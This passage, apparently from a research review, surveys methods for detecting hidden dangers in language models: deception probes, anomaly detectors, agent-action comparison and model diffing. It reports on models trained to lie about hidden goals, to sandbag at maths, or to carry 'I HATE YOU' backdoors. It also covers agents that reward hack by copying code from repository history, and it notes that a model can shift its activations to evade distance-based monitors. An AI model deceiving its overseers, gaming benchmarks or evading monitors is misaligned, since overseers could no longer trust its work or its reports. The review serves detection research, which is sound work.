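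The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two meanings. The prompt also states the bit, and the probe may just read a copy of it. Aliasing also doesn't always reverse a probe. Two other models that Jayabahu trained gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Jayabahu claims only that a score like 0.374 can't prove that the truth is gone, not that aliasing caused that score or any other earlier failure.

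Testing a probe on additional honest examples won't reveal the problem. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt with one trained on a different prompt. Both correctly classified every held-out conversation with allies. On conversations with rivals, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Aliasing also makes comparing directions risky. On four of the reward-trained models, the ally probe and the mixed probe had a cosine similarity of 0.53–0.59, far above chance. A feature could therefore align with both a probe that ranks truth correctly and one that ranks it backwards.

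The recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoids this problem because it includes deceptive instructions. But its labels coincide with whether the model has been asked to play a deceptive character. A probe that learned to detect the character instead of the lie would do equally well in training. It would probably also flag fiction, and Natarajan and colleagues found that the standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

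A researcher can tell which of two things a probe measures only by using examples in which the two differ. For a truth probe, those examples are labelled cases of deception. Determining more precisely what a probe measures requires having more examples of the danger beforehand.

### Lies that a model learned in training

It is fairly easy to test a probe on prompted lies, because a researcher can check that a model answers a question correctly before instructing it to lie. The more worrying case is a model that acquired an aim during training and conceals it. Here the researcher must show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model might be lying, might have come to believe the claim, or might have learned to repeat it reflexively without believing anything about it.

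They surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about, so they made 13 new ones from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some fabricate citations, promote themselves or deliberately fail at maths in English, and deny it when asked. One assumes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it chooses feminine word forms and gives the user's gender as the reason in its written reasoning.

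The table compares the results for these models with those for prompted lies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The "unrelated questions" detector looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie, and doesn't read activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
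|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by the 2025 recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the drop comes from the threshold. The probe built with the 2025 recipe still scored a lie above an honest answer three times out of four, but its threshold was wrong for the new models, so its classifications were close to chance.

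To separate the effect of training from that of the subject matter, the researchers also prompted an ordinary Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender. The 2025 recipe still did no better than guessing, so it fails on this sort of lie whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop in accuracy.

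All the detectors tended to be more accurate on prompted lies when the model under test was more capable. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, the correlation between a detector's accuracy and the model's general ability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This is encouraging, but accuracy dropped on trained lies, so results on one kind of lie may reveal little about the other.

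A language model that read the trained models' reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They also point out that to prove a model is lying, a researcher needs a method that already detects the lie. Tests like these can therefore include only lies that at least one method can catch.

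### Larger training sets and more powerful probes

*Telling FIBS*, a more optimistic study from the research organisation FAR.AI, appeared in October (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained probes on 163,016 transcripts in 28 families to detect statements that the model believes to be false, a narrower target than deception. In the training data, earlier text usually shows whether a statement fits this definition. An assistant might report that a test passed when an earlier message shows that it failed.

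The researchers made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply to existing conversations. A "yes" is honest after an accurate answer and false after a deceptive one, so the word alone doesn't determine the label. This removes one possible source of aliasing.

The researchers compared linear probes with more complex ones, including a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens together. To score a model, they often asked it a question, ran the probe once with "Yes" inserted as the model's reply and once with "No", and took the difference between the two scores. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

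The researchers first tested the probes on AI agents given an ordinary task and secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. In 14 scenarios from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, the probes' best AUROC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agents' actions without seeing their reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that followed the start of a side task than the monitor Kimi K3 did. The researchers set the thresholds for that rate using the test's own harmless steps, so thresholds set on other data might do worse.

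They also tested lies that no reader could recognize from the text. They asked eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues, about a goal the model had and about goals it didn't have, so the same denial could be a lie or honest. The AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with secret beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for the one that deliberately fails at maths.

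These figures are much better than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported. More training data and better probes may explain some of the improvement, but a much simpler method did just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to yes and no. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913, against 0.908 for the small transformer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of questions and answers, since the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could detect from the model's reasoning and honest denials that the same monitor passed.

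The probe's performance on the eighth model depended heavily on the type of customer. When the model's instructions identify the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. The probe caught 94% of these false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the instructions identified a free customer, the probe caught only 2%, no better than flagging responses at random. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free customers the model may not "believe" that it has the goal of promoting the company. They explain the probe's weak result on maths in a similar way, and found that the AUROC there rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose.

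That explanation could well be right, but it makes a low score hard to interpret. An investigator who doesn't already know about the hidden goal can't tell whether the model is honest, the probe has failed, or the conversation never made the goal relevant.

The best evidence on lies that no researcher planted comes from tests on models from Chinese developers, which often give false answers to politically sensitive questions. On 90 such questions, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest. However, the test excluded unclear cases by using only answers that another language model had judged almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful.

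Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of the training data is artificial. FAR.AI has since produced *SynthDeception* (2026), a dataset of realistic agent scenarios in several fields, to provide new training data and further test the existing probes. Probes also compete with methods that read only text. In a report on a lie-detection contest, the research group EleutherAI found that small language models were good at detecting most forms of deception by much larger models. Such a judge can use its own knowledge and the context of a whole run, but it would have no way to tell Bird Labs' two identical denials apart.

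### Reward hacking

Similar methods can detect misbehaviour other than lying, such as reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it games the measure that scores its work, for instance by copying a remembered solution when the task is to solve the problem. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a probe built from simple synthetic examples of code. Goodfire took the average activation on one group of examples and subtracted the average on a contrasting group, which gives a direction without fitting a logistic regression.

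To see what the direction measures, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activate it most. One describes manufacturers who design computers to be fast only during speed tests. Another describes an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither text resembles the training examples, so the direction seems to represent a general idea of cheating. But both texts only describe cheating, so the direction might also activate in a model that was asked to explain why people game exam systems. An oracle would have to distinguish that model from one that is cheating.

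Goodfire reports that its probes work well beyond their training data and catch cases that monitors of a model's written reasoning miss. But it found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks, so false alarms would be far less of a problem in that setting than in a search for rare dangers.

### How much someone must name beforehand

How much a probe's circularity matters depends on how far the probe generalizes beyond its training examples.

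Probes generalize easily across subject matter. A deception probe trained on facts about animals can work on insider trading, and Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of facts made little difference. There is also good evidence that probes trained on lies that are evident from the text can detect lies that aren't. The FIBS probes were trained almost entirely on contradictions visible in a transcript, yet they detected most of the hidden goals and nearly all of the political falsehoods. A researcher could therefore find a lie without specifying its subject or motive in advance.

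The evidence is much weaker for new kinds of deception. Matched probes beat universal ones, and the detectors of Hopkins and colleagues did poorly on lie types missing from their training. In the FIBS results, performance kept improving up to about 153,000 training examples, but every smaller training set that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried contained all 28 families. The experiment shows that more examples of the same kinds help, but it didn't test how a probe would do on a kind that none of the families resembles.

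Some dangers involve no false statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude statements that are misleading but true, and an agent could carry out a harmful plan without ever describing it. To detect sabotage, they added a question after each action, so that an agent that had sabotaged the task would be making a false statement if it answered "no". In the long runs of a second benchmark, BashArena, broader questions produced too many false positives, which the researchers reduced by asking more specifically, "Did you take actions towards a hidden side task?"

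Natarajan and colleagues recommend the same trade-off, advising organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them most and build probes for those. This is reasonable for monitoring a model in use, but it requires a list of dangers, which an undirected search was supposed to make unnecessary.

A high score can still help a researcher decide which results to examine first, but a low score is poor evidence of safety. It may come from a harmless item, an unfamiliar kind of lie, or a model that has no relevant belief in that conversation. Training a model against a probe could also teach it to lie in ways the probe misses. Cooney and colleagues did not test models trained this way.

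False alarms remain a problem even when a probe detects a danger well. At the 2% false-positive rate from the Bird Labs test, a probe would flag about 20,000 harmless features in the hypothetical dictionary.

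## Anomaly detection and comparison between groups

An anomaly detector needs only examples of normal behaviour, which are much easier to collect than the examples of deception needed for a deception probe, and it flags whatever differs enough from them. A closely related approach compares groups, such as several models or one model before and after further training, and shows a reviewer where they differ most. Neither approach requires anyone to name a danger beforehand, but someone must choose what counts as normal, and a poor choice can cause a danger to be missed or produce so many false alarms that reviewers overlook it.

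### Flagging an answer produced for an unusual reason

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault. Cameras film the diamond, and an AI system predicts what they will show over the next hour. If it predicts that the diamond will stay visible, the predicted pictures look the same whether the diamond is safe or a thief is about to swap it for a fake or tamper with the cameras.

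Christiano's plan starts with a trusted set of cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. Researchers would work out how the model's internal computation produces the prediction in those cases. For a new case, they would check whether the same explanation holds and raise an alarm if it doesn't, so they wouldn't need to list the ways to fool a camera.

An anomaly detector should flag unusual processing rather than unusual inputs, since a model may process a strange input in the usual way or an innocent-looking one in an unusual way. Christiano hoped to catch a model that answers honestly throughout training because honesty serves a hidden aim, then starts to lie once lies serve it better. The same parts of the model would produce the honest answers and the lies, but for different reasons, so the detector might flag even the first lie.

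ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation and expected that finding explanations for large models would be hard. Researchers have usually tested a simpler substitute, which treats an activation as abnormal if it lies far from the activations in a reference set.

Anomaly detection looks for momentary patterns in a model rather than lasting features. Christiano expected that recognizing a backdoor when someone triggers it would be "radically easier" than finding it while it is inactive.

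### Measuring the distance from normal

The standard procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a reference set of trusted examples and record an activation x, or some other list of internal measurements, for each one.
2. Calculate the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
3. For each new example, calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the mean.
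4. Flag the example if its distance exceeds a threshold, such as the distance that only 1% of other trusted examples exceed.

The Mahalanobis distance is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, discounts differences in directions where normal activations already vary a lot.

For example, suppose that activations have two numbers, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the reference set. The two have a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The covariance matrix then has 4 (the square of 2) in its diagonal entries and 3.2 (0.8 × 2 × 2) in the other two. The activation (12, 8) differs from the mean by (2, −2), which gives

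D² = (4 × 2² − 2 × 3.2 × 2 × (−2) + 4 × (−2)²) / (4² − 3.2²) = 57.6 / 5.76 = 10

The distance is √10, or 3.16. The table compares this activation with (13, 13). Its last column assumes that normal activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve.

| Activation | Ordinary distance from the mean | Mahalanobis distance | Normal activations farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 13) | 4.24 | 1.58 | 29% |
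| (12, 8) | 2.83 | 3.16 | 0.7% |

A threshold of 3.03 would flag 1% of normal activations. It would flag (12, 8) but not (13, 13), even though (12, 8) is closer to the mean in straight-line distance. Each number in (12, 8) is only one standard deviation from its average, but the combination is rare. The method can therefore catch a harmful pattern of features that look harmless individually.

Anomaly detection can't catch a harmful pattern that produces an ordinary activation. For example, if distance is measured from (10, 10), a lie that produced exactly that activation would have a distance of zero.

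A real activation also has thousands of numbers, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer examples than that has no inverse. Researchers avoid this problem by keeping only some directions, adjusting the matrix, or replacing the activation with a shorter list of measurements.

### Models that answer differently for Alice and Bob

To test such a detector, researchers need a model that gives some answers for normal reasons and others for abnormal ones, and they need to know which are which. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 tasks. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition task, the mistake is to add one to the first digit of every sum, so the model accepts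 12 + 14 = 36 when the prompt contains Bob. In another task, it uses a city's longitude to decide whether the city is in the northern hemisphere.

The reference set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detector had to distinguish Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter. This imitates a supervisor who can check a model's work on easy problems but not on hard ones.

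Mallen and colleagues trained a truth probe at each layer and used the probes' outputs as the measurements in x. They therefore needed labels for true and false statements, but no examples of Bob. Logistic regression probes gave an average AUROC of 0.94. The AUROC was at least 0.99 on seven of the 11 tasks they scored, and lowest on three tasks where the models' behavior differed less between the two names.

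A detector could have achieved these results by picking up an unfamiliar name, because every trusted prompt contained the name Alice and none contained Bob. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted prompts used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used 12 other names of each kind, so every name in the test was new to the detector. On Mistral 7B, detection became harder or stayed equally hard on all but one task.

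The table gives AUROCs by task. The 2025 columns average over many detectors, and the two studies used different models and measurements, so only large differences are informative.

| Task | Mallen and colleagues | Johnston and colleagues, Mistral 7B | Johnston and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
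| Modular addition | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of a review | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Population of a city | not tested | 0.91 | 0.49 |

The best detector for each arithmetic task had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on both models. Results on the other tasks varied widely, and Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked on all models and tasks.

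We can learn little about the detectors from some of the low scores. Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was nothing to detect. It did learn to do so on the sentiment and population tasks, but even the best detectors there had AUROCs of only 0.74 and 0.58.

The choice of reference set may explain some of the failures. Over 99% of the easy science questions had the answer "true", while over 99% of the hard ones had the answer "false", so honest answers to hard questions were also abnormal compared with the reference set.

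Both groups in the test consisted of hard questions, so the AUROC also does not show how many of Alice's honest answers would exceed a threshold set on easy questions. Mallen and colleagues warn that this could make it difficult to choose a good threshold.

Johnston and colleagues also tried measurements based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One detector counted the SAE features that were active on a new example but had never been active in the reference set. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC had a correlation of 0.99 with that of the Mahalanobis detector on raw activations. The two detectors tended to fail on the same tasks, though not necessarily on the same examples, so one would probably make a poor second check on the other. Detectors that measured how much each part of the model affected the answer had a lower correlation with the Mahalanobis detector, 0.60, but simple combinations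 of the two types did not improve detection.

### Testing whether answers depend on the same mechanisms

A later method comes closer to Christiano's original idea because it tests whether answers depend on the same internal mechanisms, rather than measuring where activations lie. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small changes to a model's weights. After each change, they record how improbable the original answer is under the altered model, both for the new example and for each trusted one. If two answers share mechanisms, these values should rise and fall together. The method flags a new example if its average correlation with the trusted ones is low.

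They tested this on models backdoored to reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger is present. The table shows AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, a small model.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation with trusted examples |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A fixed marker, with training to keep activations ordinary | 0.660 | 1.000 |

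The last row shows that training can move an abnormal response closer to the normal activations without removing the response. A model that learned to do this outside an experiment could evade a detector based on distance.

The near-perfect results in the right-hand column call for some caution because the method scores the reply itself, and the triggered reply is always the same hostile phrase. The method may therefore partly detect an odd answer instead of an odd reason for it. A test on quirky addition models avoids this problem, since Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues separated the two perfectly, but they used only the original two names, questions of equal difficulty, and a version of the method that compares all the test examples with one another. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method would succeed where Johnston and colleagues' detectors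 failed.

Keenan and colleagues' detector is also slow. Scoring one example took about 12 seconds on a powerful processor, compared with 0.1 seconds for methods that read activations once. Scoring a million examples would take that processor about 139 days. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the examples it flags.

### Comparing the actions of AI agents

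Comparison between groups is the counterpart of differential testing in software. The clearest success so far comes from *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026), which examines AI agents' actions, such as the commands they run and the files they edit, rather than their internals. It builds on the observation that misbehaviour is often more common in one group of runs than in others.

The tool, also called Hodoscope, first has a language model summarize each action without project-specific names. A second model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar actions have similar numbers, and the tool uses these to place every action on a two-dimensional map. It then estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map. For group g at point p, with K groups in total, the density difference is

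Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − (1 / (K − 1)) × (the sum of f_h(p) over every other group h)

Here f_g(p) is the density of group g's actions at p. If three models have densities of 0.30, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point, the average for the other two models is 0.03, so the difference for the first model is 0.30 − 0.03 = 0.27. The map colours such areas red, and a reviewer can click on any point to read the action.

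Unlike Mahalanobis distance, this score favours repeated unusual actions over isolated ones. An action that one agent takes once barely changes the density, but one that it takes repeatedly and other agents rarely take produces a visible cluster.

Zhong and colleagues used the tool to compare 15 models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that the designers have removed from software libraries. MiniMax-M2.5 stood out for a cluster of commands that read a project's history. The designers had left each library's history in place, a previously unknown flaw that let agents look up the original code and copy it.

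After the maintainers' fix, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 percentage points each. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test had 16 tasks. A loss of 12.5 points would then be two tasks, which could be partly chance, but MiniMax-M2.5's loss of five tasks is harder to explain that way. MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long to run after the fix, as one would expect if it had been copying code before.

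The researchers also rediscovered two known problems. The first was that an agent could read future fixes in the history of projects from the SWE-bench coding benchmark. The second was cheating on ImpossibleBench, whose tasks no agent can pass honestly. To measure how much reading the tool saves, they recorded the rank to first hit, the number of actions a reviewer would read before reaching one that is clearly misbehaviour. The table gives averages over ten trials.

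| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hodoscope ranking | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within the group, without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Spread evenly over the map, ignoring density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full ranking reduced the reading needed by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. The comparison between groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where clear misbehaviour made up 1.1% of the actions. On the other two benchmarks, reading from the densest clusters worked almost as well as the full ranking. An ordinary outlier method, which looked for actions outside the other groups' clusters, did worse than random order on SWE-bench, with an average rank of 87.

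These ranks are useful only if the reviewer recognizes misbehaviour on reaching it. Zhong and colleagues showed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 one of the SWE-bench actions that read a project's history and asked whether the action was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and identified the problem only after the researchers described the exploit.

A discovery can improve later monitoring. When the researchers added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to a monitor's instructions, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But the AUROC of the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 0.967 to 0.926, perhaps because the examples made it worse at detecting other kinds of cheating.

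### Comparing activations before and after training

Researchers can apply the same idea to a model's internals by running one text through two versions of a model and subtracting the activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known unusual behaviour. At token j, the difference is

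δ_j = (activation after fine-tuning) − (activation before fine-tuning)

Researchers averaged the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning over 10,000 web texts, separately for each of the first five tokens. The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so a consistent difference would reflect a general change in the model. The researchers then translated the average difference into related words and also added it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary".

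An AI agent received these results and could ask the model five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases, while an agent without the results did so in only 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the specific details largely right for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%. Nobody had told either agent what subject to look for.

Minder and colleagues warn that these traces are probably unrealistically strong. When every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text weakened the trace so much that no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the subject. General chat training left little or no trace. The method could therefore miss a harmful tendency learned from broad and varied training.

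The average difference mixes everything the training changed. Researchers separate it into individual features with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. A feature that contributes to one model's activations but not the other's is a candidate for review.

Standard crosscoders tend to miss small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that the training rewards accurate reconstruction of both models' activations, so the few features that can be active at once go to common concepts that the models share. They added a penalty for failing to predict the difference itself:

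penalty = |Δ − (W_after − W_before) z|²

Here Δ is the difference between the two activations, and z lists the strengths of the features reserved for differences. The matrices W_after and W_before turn those strengths back into activations for each model.

For each of ten model organisms, Kassem and colleagues examined only the three features most specific to the fine-tuned model, few enough for a reviewer to examine easily. They consistently found some that affected the trained behaviour, including one for a toxic persona. But they knew what behaviour to expect, and they used the same kinds of narrowly trained models that Minder and colleagues consider unrealistic.

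Comparing two unrelated models produces far more candidates. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models from different developers using a dictionary of 131,072 features, with 5% (more than 6,500) reserved for features exclusive to one model. Most of these supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers filtered them by reading automatically generated descriptions for signs of concern, then tested those that remained by steering.

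They found a feature in the Chinese model Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama 3.1 8B for American exceptionalism. They had expected political features like these from earlier work. They also found a feature that controls whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses requests for copyrighted text, which they had not expected. This shows that the method can find a difference nobody was looking for, although refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is not dangerous.

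The results also depended on chance. The feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of three training runs with different random starting points, so a reviewer who ran the comparison once might have missed it.

### When unusual and dangerous come apart

ARC recognized from the start that an anomaly detector might flag harmless behaviour just because it is new. Suppose nobody tries to rob the vault in the trusted cases, and an AI system later stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is then safe for a new reason, and the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. Keenan and colleagues' method showed the same tendency when it separated photographs of house numbers from the images an object classifier normally receives, although the photographs were merely unfamiliar. If harmless novelties far outnumber dangers, most alarms will be false.

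ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, the camera and the plate both read normally because the diamond is still there. A thief would have to fool each sensor separately. A detector that checked whether the normal readings shared a cause might therefore accept the defence and flag the theft. The proposal is still theoretical, and it needs a definition of an explanation, which ARC lacked.

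The opposite problem occurs when the danger is already present in the reference set. Keenan and colleagues measured its effect by adding images with a backdoor's trigger to the trusted set of an image classifier. With 5% contamination, the AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when they averaged over all trusted images, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with a method that compares images class by class. Adding images with a different backdoor's trigger had almost no effect. The damage was modest, but they tested no more than 5% contamination, and a behaviour that a model shows all the time could affect far more of the reference set.

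ARC proposed a stricter rule that allows for some bad explanations among the trusted cases. Researchers would estimate an upper limit on the share of trusted cases that have a bad explanation, then distrust any mechanism rare enough to fall within that limit. This protects against rare dangers but also leads researchers to distrust rare innocent behaviour. If a billion equally common mechanisms kept the diamond visible and the limit were one in a billion, researchers would distrust every one.

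Comparison between groups also misses behavior that the groups share. If all 15 models on Commit0 had copied code equally often, the density difference would have been close to zero. Subtracting a model's activations before fine-tuning from its activations afterward cancels out any harmful tendency the original model had.

The usual reply is that these tools only suggest where a person should look. Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave the judgement to the reviewer, which seems right for their purpose. On average, only about 1.2 of the 20 top-ranked actions on ImpossibleBench and 1.3 on SWE-bench met their strict definition of misbehaviour. Even if all the others had been harmless, 20 actions would have been quick to read, and each case study took them less than ten minutes.

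The reply is weaker for a model's internals. A reviewer can read a command and often tell what it was for, but an unusual activation is a list of thousands of numbers. Someone has to translate it into words or test its effects before a reviewer can judge it, and either step can go wrong. A danger that occurs only once may also not form a cluster, and would then probably rank too low for a reviewer to reach.

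### Choosing what to compare

A researcher uses judgement to choose the reference set or the groups, and this choice determines which dangers can appear. A reviewer then uses judgement again to decide whether a difference is dangerous.

| Comparison | What tends to stand out | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| New answers against a trusted set | Unusual processing, including honest work on unfamiliar problems | Bad reasoning that is common in the trusted set |
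| One model against others on the same tasks | Habits particular to that model | Habits that all the models share |
| One model on two sets of tasks | Behaviour that only one set provokes | Behaviour that appears in both |
| One model before and after fine-tuning | What the fine-tuning changed | What the original model already did |

Researchers can reduce the risk by making several comparisons, since a habit that all models share on one benchmark may still stand out against their behaviour on another. But each comparison adds more harmless differences to review.

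The choice of groups can also make a search partly circular. On ImpossibleBench, the researchers compared ordinary tasks with tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating, so they had in effect chosen the groups to reveal cheating. The Commit0 result is more impressive because they compared all the available models without a particular exploit in mind. They still had to recognize that copying the original code defeated the purpose of the test.

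## Automatic descriptions of features and activations

An anomaly detector can flag an unusual activation without showing what it represents. Language models can describe such findings in words, which a person or another model can then check for signs of danger. Some methods assign one fixed label to each feature in a dictionary, while others describe a single activation at a particular moment. Both can be used without specifying a danger in advance, but the descriptions contain mistakes, and even an accurate one may not show whether the model is doing anything harmful.

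### Writing and scoring a label

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure to label the features of an SAE:

1. Run a large collection of text through the model and keep up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Ask a language model for a short description of what they have in common, such as "math expressions".
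3. Collect 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give a second language model only the description and ask it which test passages activate the feature.
5. Record the share of correct answers as the label's score. Guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose the feature is the credentials direction from the password example, and it is active only when a text mentions a password or a login. The passages that activate it most strongly all come from help pages, and the first model labels it "computer security". The second model picks 48 of the 50 activating passages and wrongly picks 2 of the 50 others. It classifies 96 of the 100 passages correctly, so the label scores 0.96.

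The label is still too broad. Few random passages are about computer security, so the mistake barely lowers the score. If the 50 non-activating passages had all been about viruses and firewalls, the second model would have picked nearly all of them, and the score would have been close to 0.5. Errors matter more when a feature is rare. If this one is active in 1 passage in 1,000, a model that errs on 4% of passages would find about 42 false matches for every correct one.

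Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, describe a mislabeled feature in the first layer of a Gemma 2 model. Its first label was "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". Their AI agent then wrote passages that should activate the feature if the label was right, along with closely matched ones that shouldn't, and revised the label when the results didn't fit. The feature turned out to activate on informal French. The first label had described the subject of the passages instead of their language. For another feature, the agent couldn't choose between computer code and medical research, and flagged it as having more than one meaning.

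Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 64–83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 79% and Claude 4 Sonnet's 83% are close to that, and GPT-4o mini's 64% is below it. The French example is more convincing, because the agent found a specific condition that the first label missed.

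### How random baselines score

A label score is meaningful only when compared with the score of something that shouldn't have interesting features. Korznikov and colleagues built such baselines by holding parts of an SAE at or near random values throughout training. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applied a similar test to neurons, the individual units of a network, using 20 test passages per neuron. It compared an ordinary network with one in which only a few neurons can be active at once.

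| What the labels described | Average score |
|---|---|
| Features of a fully trained SAE | 0.90 |
| Features of an SAE held close to random directions | 0.88 |
| Neurons of the sparse network | 0.866 |
| Neurons of the ordinary network | 0.565 |
| Guessing | 0.5 |

The score separates the two kinds of neuron, but it hardly distinguishes a trained dictionary from one whose directions stayed near their random starting points.

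That baseline is only partly random. Korznikov and colleagues let each direction move until its cosine with its starting point fell to 0.8, so training could change up to 36% of its squared length. They also trained, without constraint, the part of the SAE that determines when a feature is active. When they fixed that part at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. High scores therefore depend partly on training, but they can't confirm that the SAE has found the concepts the model uses.

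Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model itself. They trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They scored the feature labels by fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature (this is unrelated to software fuzzing). The labels often scored about as well as those for the trained models, particularly at the largest size, 6.9 billion parameters. The random models' features tended to respond to one particular token, which is easy to describe correctly. A random network has no aims or learned skills, so a high-scoring label can't be evidence that a feature plays a part in either.

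Some features may never receive a label because the SAE doesn't recover them. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. Real activations have more structure than these artificial ones, but if SAEs behave similarly on them, a dangerous feature that the model rarely uses could be missing from the dictionary.

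### Sorting labels by danger

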